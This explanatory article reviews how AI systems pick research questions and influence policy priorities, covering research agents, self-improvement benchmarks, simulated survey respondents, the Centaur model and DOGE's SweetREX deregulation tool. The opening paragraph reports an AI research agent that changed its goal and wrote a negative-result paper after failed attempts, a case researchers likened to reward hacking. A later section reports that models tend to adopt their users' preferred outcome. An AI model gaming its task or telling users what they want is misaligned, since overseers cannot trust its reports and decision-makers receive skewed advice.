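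In the other project, the agent changed the goal. It began by asking how to build a detector, but after several attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, thought this was a huge leap from a few unsuccessful tests. Some of the researchers considered it close to reward hacking, though the agent hadn't hidden or invented any results. Its instructions required a paper and gave it no option to report failure, so a negative result was one of the few ways to finish.

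Over about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewing agent never recommended accepting their drafts. They responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A person whose paper kept failing review might have returned to the original question while there was still time.

The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. Unlike the earlier agent, this one spent its budget too fast, running out in just over two days, but its work had similar weaknesses. It did find a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

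Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, as they disclose. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model on this kind of work, and human researchers would have had far longer than six days. Still, the reviewers mainly criticized the choices of data and experiments, which more time might not have improved.

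### Open goals and specific ones

If agents struggle to turn a broad question into a good line of research, a more specific goal might help. *RSI-Env* (2026) partly tests this with agents that try to improve themselves. In some runs, the agent had an open goal of general improvement, and in others, the goal named an ability, such as reasoning or knowledge. In a third set of runs, the agent could also see its scores on standard tests.

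The table shows percentage scores on three of these tests. The "named ability" column gives the run whose goal matched the test.

| Test | At the start | Open goal | Named ability | With test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 12.4 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 82.0 | 77.2 | 88.0 | 65.6 |

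With an open goal, the agent became worse at two of the three abilities. When the goal named an ability to improve, the agent got better at computer tasks and factual knowledge, though the agent that set out to improve its knowledge became worse at difficult science questions. Providing test scores helped most in mathematics and computer tasks, but the agent with scores did worst on factual questions, falling more than 16 points below where it began.

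Small differences here may be due to chance, because there was one run for each named ability and the gap between 53.3% and 60.0% on AIME is two problems out of 30. The larger changes suggest that specific goals help an agent improve the abilities they name, sometimes at the expense of others, so someone still has to decide which losses are acceptable.

### Who sets the agenda at AI companies

AI companies have strong reasons to hand over research to AI systems, and they say they are making rapid progress. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, a project the company already wanted to do, and saved its researchers several weeks.

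In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 statement, OpenAI said it had reached its target of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities".

Anthropic reported in the same month that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The category covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, so the figure doesn't show what share of projects Claude chose. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

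Both statements come from the companies, and no outsider has published a check of them. Even if they are true, models could still have a lot of influence over lower-level decisions. A researcher who sets a priority and then accepts most of the experiments a model suggests still formally makes the decisions, but the model has shaped what the company learns.

### Wider search and narrower science

These systems are attractive mainly because they can consider far more possibilities than people can. Tim Rocktäschel, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and University College London, told Science News that language models make a "prohibitively large search space" manageable. Kosmos pursued its flippase idea using data that laboratories already had, and such data must contain many other patterns that nobody has had time to look for.

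A tool that helps each scientist search can still narrow what scientists study as a group. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but AI use was associated with an approximately 4.6% smaller range of topics.

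The study can show that AI use and narrower topics go together across a very large body of work. It can't easily show that one caused the other, because scientists weren't assigned to use AI at random, and those who took it up may already have been working on popular topics with plenty of data. The study also covers several decades of AI methods, most of which analysed data and didn't suggest what to study. Its result is a reason to watch for narrowing when models pick questions, but it doesn't measure how much narrowing they cause.

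If thousands of laboratories ask the same model what is interesting, they may get similar answers, as shoppers did when they used the same buying agent. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Science News that language models are "super normie" because they roughly average the internet. He added that this could be useful for producing ideas that are "novel but not too novel".

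Using several models may help a laboratory get more varied suggestions. When Mishra and colleagues combined ratings from three Mistral models and o3, the mixture matched the spread of human opinion about as well as one half of the human group matched the other. Adding more models tended to make the match worse, and combining GPT-5 with o3 was barely better than using either alone. A laboratory should therefore check that its models actually disagree.

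Matching human taste may be the wrong aim. A question can be useful even if no person would have picked it, and a system that only reproduced scientists' preferences would also reproduce their blind spots. Clune hopes that a system which keeps building on its own discoveries will eventually produce ideas "not rooted in human ways of thinking". Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, doubts that OMNI-EPIC can do this yet, because the models inside it learned from human data and no longer change.

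This is a good reason not to reject a question for seeming odd, but a weaker reason to trust the system's choice, since most odd questions are presumably odd because they lead nowhere. A laboratory might still accept many poor ideas to get an occasional brilliant one, but the projects that Si and colleagues studied show no sign of that mix. Overall scores for the model's ideas varied slightly less than those for human ideas (standard deviations of 1.46 and 1.59), though these figures also include disagreement between reviewers.

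Unusual questions can also be dangerous. Cong Lu, who worked on the game-exploring system in Clune's laboratory, calls open-ended AI "one of the most dangerous areas of machine learning" because nothing guarantees that it will stick to safe ideas. Foerster thinks open-ended systems could instead make AI safer by producing agents with different interests that keep one another in check. Yoshua Bengio has proposed avoiding the problem by building scientific AI that has no goals of its own.

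How much freedom a system should have probably depends on how easily someone can test its choices. Checking a strange mathematical conjecture may take only some computing time, and checking a strange pattern in an existing dataset may take an afternoon, but testing a strange idea in a clinical trial could take years and expose patients to harm. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists two remedies that follow from Si and colleagues' work: training models to predict how an experiment will turn out, and feeding the results of completed experiments into the next round of ideas. Either would reward ideas for working and not just for sounding good. They would work best in fields where results arrive quickly, so a system trained this way might learn to avoid questions that take ten years to answer.

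## Simulated respondents in policy research

Governments also have to choose which problems to work on, and surveys are one way to find out what the public wants. But surveys are becoming harder to run. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that only 0.5–2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Some researchers and polling firms have therefore started using simulated respondents (also called "silicon subjects"), which are language models that answer a survey or experiment in place of a person.

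### From a persona to a priority

To build a simulated sample, an analyst writes a persona prompt describing one person, such as a 52-year-old married woman with a degree who calls herself a moderate and sometimes follows politics. The analyst adds a survey question, records the model's answer and repeats the process until there are a thousand answers. The analyst then treats these as a sample of the public and calculates averages, percentages and differences between groups.

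The descriptions usually come from people who took part in a real survey. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, explain why. A language model learns from text on the internet, and the people who write there aren't a cross-section of any country. If *B* is a person's background and *V* is their vote, then

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*)

with the sum running over all backgrounds. The real survey supplies P(*B*), the share of the population with each background. The model supplies P(*V* | *B*), the way people with that background vote. If the model is wrong about how retired farmers vote, including the right number of retired farmers won't help.

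An analyst can let a model choose goals this way without meaning to. Suppose a city council asks 1,000 simulated residents to rate their concern about rents, crime, buses and flooding, then spends its research budget on the two problems with the highest scores. If real residents would have put flooding first and the simulated ones put it last, the model set the council's priorities, though the council would probably say the public had. The model's role would be clearer if a councillor had asked a chatbot what the city should work on.

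### A correct average that describes nobody

Suppose the same city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and asks residents to rate the idea from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The half who drive to work all answer 1, and the half who don't drive all answer 5. The mean is 3. Every answer is 2 points away from it, so the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.

If half of residents answer 1 and half answer 5 when asked about a charge, a model that answers 3 for every resident has exactly the right mean, but its standard deviation is zero and its answer matches no resident's. A model that answers 1 or 5 at random would have the right mean and standard deviation, but its answers wouldn't help predict which residents oppose the charge.

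| Question | Real residents | Model that always answers 3 | Model that answers 1 or 5 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the average rating? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How many strongly oppose the charge? | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| How many drivers strongly oppose it? | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Losing the variation between respondents doesn't matter if a policy question needs only an average or a total. For example, a city can estimate how many bus tickets it will sell by multiplying the average number per resident by the number of residents. But it needs the variation to estimate how many people would vote against a charge, which groups would lose by it, or whether a compromise would satisfy anyone. A council that trusted a model without this variation might expect indifference and face protests.

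The same error can distort priorities. If a tenth of residents live by the river and rate their concern about flooding at 10, while everyone else rates it at 1, the average is 1.9. Litter would rank higher if everyone rated it at 4. An analyst with real answers can find the people by the river by checking individual ratings, but this is impossible if a model gives every simulated resident the same answer.

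### Early tests on American voters

Argyle and colleagues ran the first major test of simulated respondents, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They took people's backgrounds from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and turned each into a short first-person description ending in an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted. GPT-3 then gave a probability for each candidate's name.

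| Election | Average probability GPT-3 gave the Republican | Respondents who reported voting Republican | Individual votes GPT-3 matched | Matched among pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

The 2020 figures are especially interesting because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, before the election. However, the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, which make most American votes easy to guess. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans but did little better than chance for independents in 2020. Campaigns and governments often want to understand independents most.

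Argyle and colleagues wanted a model to reproduce the patterns within a population, a property they call algorithmic fidelity, and didn't expect it to match individuals. In another test, GPT-3 predicted a person's answer to one survey question from their answers to eleven others, and the links between questions were about as strong as in the human data. They concluded that researchers studying US politics could confidently use simulated samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects.

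Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, were less hopeful. They gave ChatGPT the characteristics of 7,530 ANES respondents and asked it 30 times per respondent how warmly that person felt towards various groups, from 0 to 100. The averages were fairly close to the human ones and the order of the groups was largely right, which is encouraging for anyone who needs only a rough ranking.

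The model's answers varied too little, however, particularly on feelings about racial and religious groups. The model also exaggerated the differences between parties. Its simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and such gaps reached 10 to 20 points. A politician who relied on these answers would think the country is more hostile than it is and might give up on a compromise that real voters would accept.

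The simulated data reproduced relationships between variables less accurately. The researchers estimated how feelings varied with characteristics such as age, income and education, first from human answers and then from ChatGPT's. The two estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those they had opposite signs. An analyst using the simulated data would therefore have got the direction wrong for about 15% of all the relationships, for example by concluding that a feeling grows warmer with age when it grows cooler.

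The answers also depended on the wording and the date. Leaving politics out of the description greatly increased the errors for political groups. When the researchers ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, the best-fitting line between the two sets of answers was

July score = 19 + 0.75 × April score

so an April score of 20 corresponded to about 34 in July. OpenAI had updated the model in between. A council that repeated its survey after such an update might think that public opinion had shifted.

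Bisbee and colleagues consider this an easy test, since it used American opinion, a famous survey and years covered by the model's training. They also argue that, without a full census of opinion to check against, it would be irresponsible to assume that the ANES misrepresents the public and ChatGPT is closer to the truth.

### Digital twins built from long questionnaires

A persona prompt with a dozen facts fits many people, so researchers have tried giving models much more information. Earp and colleagues cited one such attempt, which built simulations from interviews, in their defence of patient prediction. Another, Twin-2K-500, created digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions. In its first test, the twins were 88% as accurate at predicting people's answers as the people were at repeating them, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental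 effects found in the human data.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They invited the original participants to join 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared the participants' answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. They also tested versions of the model with less information. In the table, a perfect match would score 1 for accuracy, and the correlation shows how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people.

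| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The long questionnaire took people nearly two and a half hours on average, but it produced no statistically significant improvement in the twins' accuracy over using 14 demographic facts. It improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

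The interview study had reported a much higher correlation, but it compared each person's answers with their simulation's across many questions. A simulation can do well on that measure by reproducing preferences that nearly everybody shares, such as preferring clean water to higher taxes. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and tested whether the twins' answers distinguished people who would score high from those who would score low. An analyst needs to make that distinction to find out who opposes a road charge.

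The twins' averages were also off by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten real people. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because the error comes from the model. If ratings of concern have a standard deviation of 2 points, a typical error is 0.7 points. A council could easily rank two problems in the wrong order if their true averages were 6.8 and 6.4, though probably not if they were 8 and 3.

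Policymakers may care more about what would change people's minds than about what people think now. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier studies found that language models can predict the direction of an experiment's effect but tend to overestimate its size. Such predictions could be enough to rule out a leaflet that would backfire, but they are less useful for deciding whether a leaflet is worth printing, because a predicted gain of ten points might turn out to be two. The digital twins were also too rational, which matters for policies that rely on people's habits and mistakes, such as automatic enrolment in a pension.

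### Why models give the same answer too often

Part of the problem is that companies train their models to be assistants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that companies had trained further to follow instructions or reason. They used Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The base models predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison.

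The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer assistants may therefore be worse stand-ins for people even as they become more useful. This may also partly explain why the original GPT-3 did better than ChatGPT, though the two teams asked different questions.

Adding facts about a participant, such as age and education, barely changed the models' predictions. Such facts might still help in opinion surveys, because the models in this test had already seen the participant's earlier responses, and age is probably a better predictor of someone's view of pensions than of which button they press.

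Some models can describe how opinion divides but don't reproduce the division when they answer as one respondent at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model chose between two answers 200 times and gave the same answer every time. When the researchers asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly put 70% on one answer and 30% on the other.

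An analyst studying the road charge could therefore ask a model what share of residents would give each rating, rather than ask it to simulate a thousand residents. This may recover some of the lost variation, though the estimated shares can still be wrong. To learn who is on each side, the analyst would also have to ask about each group separately, and the model would have to estimate accurately how the groups differ.

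The gap remains with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of producing simulated samples with GPT-5.4. The fast method was at least as good, but both samples differed meaningfully from the human one. Results also vary by country. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which simulated and real country averages had a median correlation of −0.03. Telling the model which country each person lived in raised the median to 0.52, but the correlation varied widely between questions.

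The analyst's choices are another source of error. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, how much demographic information to include, and how to present the questions in a scale. If each had three reasonable settings, there would be 81 versions of the same survey. An official who favoured one priority could keep trying versions until the simulated respondents supported it.

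### Use by pollsters and governments

Polling firms are interested in simulated respondents but cautious about them. Verasight reports that Gallup has begun researching whether digital twins could work for its business, and that other firms have launched research or products. Verasight also describes a journal article in which a model reproduced state results from the 2020 presidential election with a correlation above 0.9. Because those results were public, the model may have learned them in training, so the close match is weak evidence that it could predict opinion on a new policy.

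Simulated respondents performed poorly in Verasight's tests. In the first, which Al-Sibai reported for the website Futurism, G. Elliott Morris compared 1,500 simulated respondents with 1,500 real ones and found that the six OpenAI models he used reflected people's views very poorly. For a later test, reported in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, then asked those questions of 2,000 American adults and a matching simulated sample. The simulation failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the academic studies had similar findings.

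Molinaro and colleagues write that policymakers increasingly use AI agents to model people's behaviour or replace survey respondents, and warn that this could lead to misguided legislation. There seems to be no public record of a government basing a particular decision on simulated answers. This is only partly reassuring, because a ministry could use such answers to decide which problems deserve a proper survey without mentioning them in anything it publishes.

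### How Centaur learned to predict people

If assistants make poor respondents because companies train them for something else, researchers could train a model to imitate people instead. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents such a model, Centaur, which is one of the five models in the potion game.

The team collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each session as text to create a dataset called Psych-101. A session might describe two slot machines and record which one the participant chose each time and what it paid. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices. They left the original model unchanged and trained added parameters equal to 0.15% of its size, which took about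 five days on one processor.

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. If a model gives probability *p* to the choice that a person then makes, its error on that choice is

error = −ln *p*

so a confident correct prediction scores close to zero. Centaur's average error was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

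Centaur also did better than untuned Llama on experiments outside its training data. Some changed only the story of an experiment it had been trained on, replacing spaceships with magic carpets, while one tested logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data. The team claimed that Centaur could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words. If that were true, a ministry could describe a new tax or benefit to the model and see how a simulated public responds.

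### What Centaur's critics found

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the same key five times will often press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Centaur still beat the specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the task from the prompt. On some other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed. This is a serious problem for policy research because people haven't yet made any choices under a rule that is only proposed.

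Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed everything except the participants' key presses, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on two tasks. When they replaced the original instructions with an instruction to always answer "J", it beat those models on all four, although a model that followed the new instruction would have predicted people badly. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

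The test with the false instruction is open to objection because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the prompt showed participants pressing other keys. A person asked to make the same prediction might reasonably ignore the instruction too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than without them, so it was using them to some extent. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the study didn't refute the wider programme but did shift the burden of proof.

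Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than simulating a whole session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate the difference with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap after 50 turns. A model that predicts "same as last time" will be right about most of a person's choices, because its input includes the person's previous choice, but it may never switch machines when it plays alone and can only repeat its own.

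Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted people's choices in this task better than Llama did, but in some runs without human choices to guide it, it kept choosing the machine that had stopped paying. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in another slot-machine game and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't adjust its choices to the number of turns remaining. A model can therefore match people's average score without behaving as they do. This matters for a ministry simulating a policy, because Centaur would have to act without real choices to guide it.

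Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur proposes no mechanism, so it could learn to predict that pattern as easily as the one people actually show. They call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. They also note that Centaur's developers never gave people the text versions of the experiments, so nobody knows how much of the difference between Centaur and human participants comes from the format.

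A model that predicts behaviour without explaining it may still be useful to a forecaster if its predictions can be checked. Namazova and colleagues observe that AlphaFold is very useful even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Scientists have checked AlphaFold against many known structures. When a government considers a policy that nobody has tried, there are no results to check against, but an explanation of why people behave as they do would give some reason to expect the prediction to hold.

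Centaur's creators don't seem to have replied to these criticisms directly, and they hadn't answered Live Science's questions by the time it published. The closest thing to a reply is a result in their 2026 paper. On tasks that weren't in its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This makes it less likely that Centaur had only memorised its training experiments. It doesn't refute Xie and Zhu's criticism, because relying on people's earlier choices would also improve predictions on new tasks.

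### Piloting questions and correcting the answers

Simulated respondents are easiest to defend as a rehearsal for a real survey. Argyle and colleagues suggest using them to try out different wordings, choose between measures and plan the analysis. One of their studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3. If simulated residents misread "congestion zone" as a place with bad air, an analyst can rewrite the question before any real resident sees it. If real residents would have understood the original wording, the analyst loses a few minutes.

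Companies use a similar approach to test products. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which a model writes a free-text opinion of a product and software turns the text into a rating. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method reproduced people's rankings about 90% as reliably as people reproduced their own, and its ratings had a realistic spread. This suggests that asking the model directly for a number causes some of the lost variation, though people's opinions of personal-care products may be easier to predict than their opinions on taxes.

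Simulated respondents can mislead researchers even when used only to plan a survey of real people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a researcher would need to survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hostility between American parties. The calculation gave 16 people using ChatGPT's answers and 129 using human data, because ChatGPT's answers overstated the rise and varied too little. A survey of 16 people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the real change.

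Scientists use simulated experiments in a similar way. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from Centaur's choices in simulated experiments, and the researchers then tested those theories on ten experiments with people. The paper reports that such theories can generalise to humans. Centaur's faults matter less here, because a theory that fits only Centaur will not fit the human data.

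Analysts can also combine simulated answers with real ones. Suppose they have digital twins of a large group of residents but can afford to survey only some of the people. They can estimate average opinion as

estimate = *R* + *w* × (*T* − *t*)

where *R* is the average real answer, *t* is the average answer from the twins of the people surveyed, *T* is the average from all the twins, and *w* is the weight given to the twins. If *R* is 3.2, *t* is 3.9, *T* is 4.0 and *w* is 1, the estimate is 3.3. The twins are 0.7 points too favourable, but this does no harm because the error appears in both *T* and *t* and cancels out, provided that the people surveyed are a random selection.

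The correction makes even poor twins safe to use, but how much precision they add depends on the correlation *r* between people and their twins. With a very large number of twins and the best choice of *w*, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *r*² times what it would be with the real answers alone. At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, a survey of 1,000 people would become about as precise as one of 1,040. At a correlation of 0.7, it would be as precise as one of nearly 2,000.

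Real answers can correct simulated ones only on questions that real people have answered. If a council drops flooding from its questionnaire because simulated residents weren't worried about it, it will collect no real answers about flooding to correct the mistake. The council could avoid this by first asking a small random sample of residents an open question about what worries them most, and using simulated respondents only after it has listed the topics to cover.

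## Government tools that propose which rules to change

Some governments have asked models which of their existing rules to change. This gives a model more direct influence over priorities than it has when a council trusts simulated residents. The best-documented case is in the United States, where the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk, built a tool to find federal regulations to delete.

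### Half of all federal rules

In July 2025, The Washington Post reported on a DOGE presentation about the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* summarises the plan. The tool would review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify about 100,000 as candidates for elimination because federal law no longer required them. DOGE wanted to remove half of all federal regulations by January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration.

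People set these targets. Trump had ordered agencies to repeal ten regulations for every new one, and DOGE chose the target of cutting half of existing regulations. The tool was meant to identify which half. The number of candidates it produced matched the target so closely that it seems to reflect the target more than an analysis of the law.

An official who wants fewer regulations treats each deletion as a means to that goal. But each regulation also has a purpose, such as protecting tenants from fire, and deleting it may mean giving up on that purpose. A tool that picks which regulations to delete is therefore also picking which public goals to drop.

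### From a spreadsheet to a draft repeal

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) describes the procedure in detail in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions it released under freedom-of-information law. SweetREX appears to be another name for the same tool. It comes from Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate who had recently been a third-year university student. Sweet told colleagues that SweetREX ran mainly on Google's Gemini models, according to Wired reporting excerpted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*.

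The software took each section of a regulation, together with the statutes that authorised it, and judged whether the law required the section. Its prompt ran to more than 8,000 words and included nine criteria for finding fault. Some were legal, such as whether a section had a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. One concerned repetition, where a section only restated the law. Three were openly matters of policy:

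- costs to private parties that appear to outweigh the public benefits
- unjustified obstacles to innovation or economic development
- undue burdens on small businesses

Staff then received a spreadsheet with one row per section and a "yes" or "no" for whether the statute required it. They could agree, disagree or exclude the section from the exercise. For each section that remained, they looked at the clauses the tool proposed cutting.

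The instructions illustrate this with an agricultural rule on sugar. Processors who knowingly sell more sugar than their allocation allows owe a penalty of three times the sugar's market value. The sample appears to mark this clause and one on damages for deletion, but leaves in place a penalty for growers who harvest too much sugar cane.

Once staff had finished, the tool would produce a marked-up copy of the regulation and draft the documents needed to repeal it. Lawyers would edit these and submit them to the White House office that reviews regulations. DOGE also planned for the tool to group public comments that made similar arguments. Staff would choose which arguments belonged in the final rule, and the tool would draft it.

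According to the slides, staff would have full control over which regulations stayed, but the instructions made deletion the "default case". A reviewer who wanted to keep a section the tool had marked for deletion had to write three or four sentences, ideally explaining why it was essential to the department's mission, legal duties or the integrity of its programmes. Deleting a section the tool had marked to keep required about one sentence, and agreeing with a deletion usually required no explanation.

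Under these rules, staff could overrule the tool, but keeping a regulation took more work than removing it, so the tool's advice was more than a suggestion. Of the four degrees of delegation, this is closest to filling in, because officials asked for the removal of whatever Congress had not required and the model interpreted that phrase in each case.

### What "required by statute" leaves open

A law might say that subsidised homes must be safe, and a regulation under it might make landlords install a carbon monoxide alarm outside every bedroom. The law doesn't mention alarms, so whether it requires something like this rule depends on how broadly someone reads "safe". If the answer is recorded in a spreadsheet only as "no", readers can't see that it depended on a choice of readings.

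The policy criteria are even more open to interpretation. Suppose the alarms cost landlords $60 million over ten years and prevent 20 deaths, or $3 million for each death prevented. The costs outweigh the benefits if preventing a death is worth $2 million, so the rule should go, but it should stay if preventing a death is worth $10 million. The criterion doesn't give a figure, so the model's recommendation will imply one, even if the output never includes a number.

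The model also had little information for such a decision. The slide listing what DOGE fed into it mentions statutes and other legal authorities, but no estimates of costs or injuries. On another slide, DOGE promised "basic economic impact", with a more complex version to follow. Without such figures, a model asked whether a rule's costs outweigh its benefits can only draw on general impressions from its training and the tone of its instructions.

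That tone favoured deregulation. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the records said that models tend to adopt their users' preferred outcome, so a prompt that leans towards deregulation will produce more deletions. This is plausible given how readily chatbots agree with their users, though nobody has published a test of SweetREX for it. A simple test would be to run the same sections through a second prompt that asks which rules are too weak, and count how many the model flags both times.

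It would also help to know whether models weigh costs and safety as the public does, but no published study seems to have compared a deregulation tool's choices with the public's. The closest evidence is from Abdel Haq and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.4 could usually predict which of two fictional lives most Americans preferred. That is mildly encouraging, but in those lives the same person enjoys any extra income and any extra years. Landlords often pay for rules that benefit tenants, so choosing which rules to change also means deciding whose interests count for more.

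The tool could also be judged by standards other than public preference. Voters elected an administration that promised to cut regulation, so its officials could argue that the tool should reflect their priorities. But an agency has to follow the statutes Congress passed, even when both the administration and the public would prefer something else.

### What happened at HUD and elsewhere

TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that DOGE claimed in its presentation that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. Recording these decisions in a spreadsheet doesn't change the law. According to Fox Business, DOGE also credited the tool in the presentation with writing "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. HUD employees confirmed to the Post that their department had used the tool.

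One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law several times and criticised regulations that were worded correctly. Avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*, a Bosnian account of the Post's findings, includes this complaint and a White House spokesman's reply that the work was at an early stage. Neither side gave an error rate. Several errors would be impressive among 1,083 sections but alarming if the employee had checked only 20.

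It is still unclear whether HUD repealed any rules based on the tool's recommendations. FedScoop's source couldn't tell from the records or the official register of rules. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems doesn't list SweetREX, and the department's press office didn't say whether HUD had deployed it. Freedom of the Press Foundation criticises HUD for withholding records of employees' interactions with AI under an exemption meant to protect candid discussion among staff.

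The administration missed the January 2026 target by a wide margin. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* reports that by July 2026 the administration had completed 752 rollbacks since the previous October and planned 702 more. Together these equal about 1.5% of the targeted 100,000, though the comparison is rough because one action can delete many sections. The totals don't show how many repeals involved AI.

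The DOGE office has since closed, but Briefly's *DOGE may be dead, but its deregulatory housing agenda lives on* reports that an official said DOGE's principles, including deregulation, remain active. Other agencies have similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported having one that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

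The evidence of use is firmer at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* says that the department released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents that didn't fit the administration's priorities. Democracy Forward is a legal organisation that opposes the administration and has sued for such records, so its description of the motive is partisan. The records concern guidance, which is generally easier to withdraw than a binding regulation.

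The safeguard in all these plans is review by staff, and the government has been losing staff. Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that HUD's legal office had lost 39% of its people by June 2025, including many of its managing attorneys. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after cuts. The official wasn't talking about SweetREX, but the problem is worse for a tool that treats deletion as the default, because a lawyer with too little time will tend to leave the default in place.

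### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) has planned to use a model to draft rules after somebody has decided they are needed. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had demonstrated Gemini to more than 100 employees the month before. The presenter said it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days, and said Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft.

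In the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a rule it intends to make. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation was missing.

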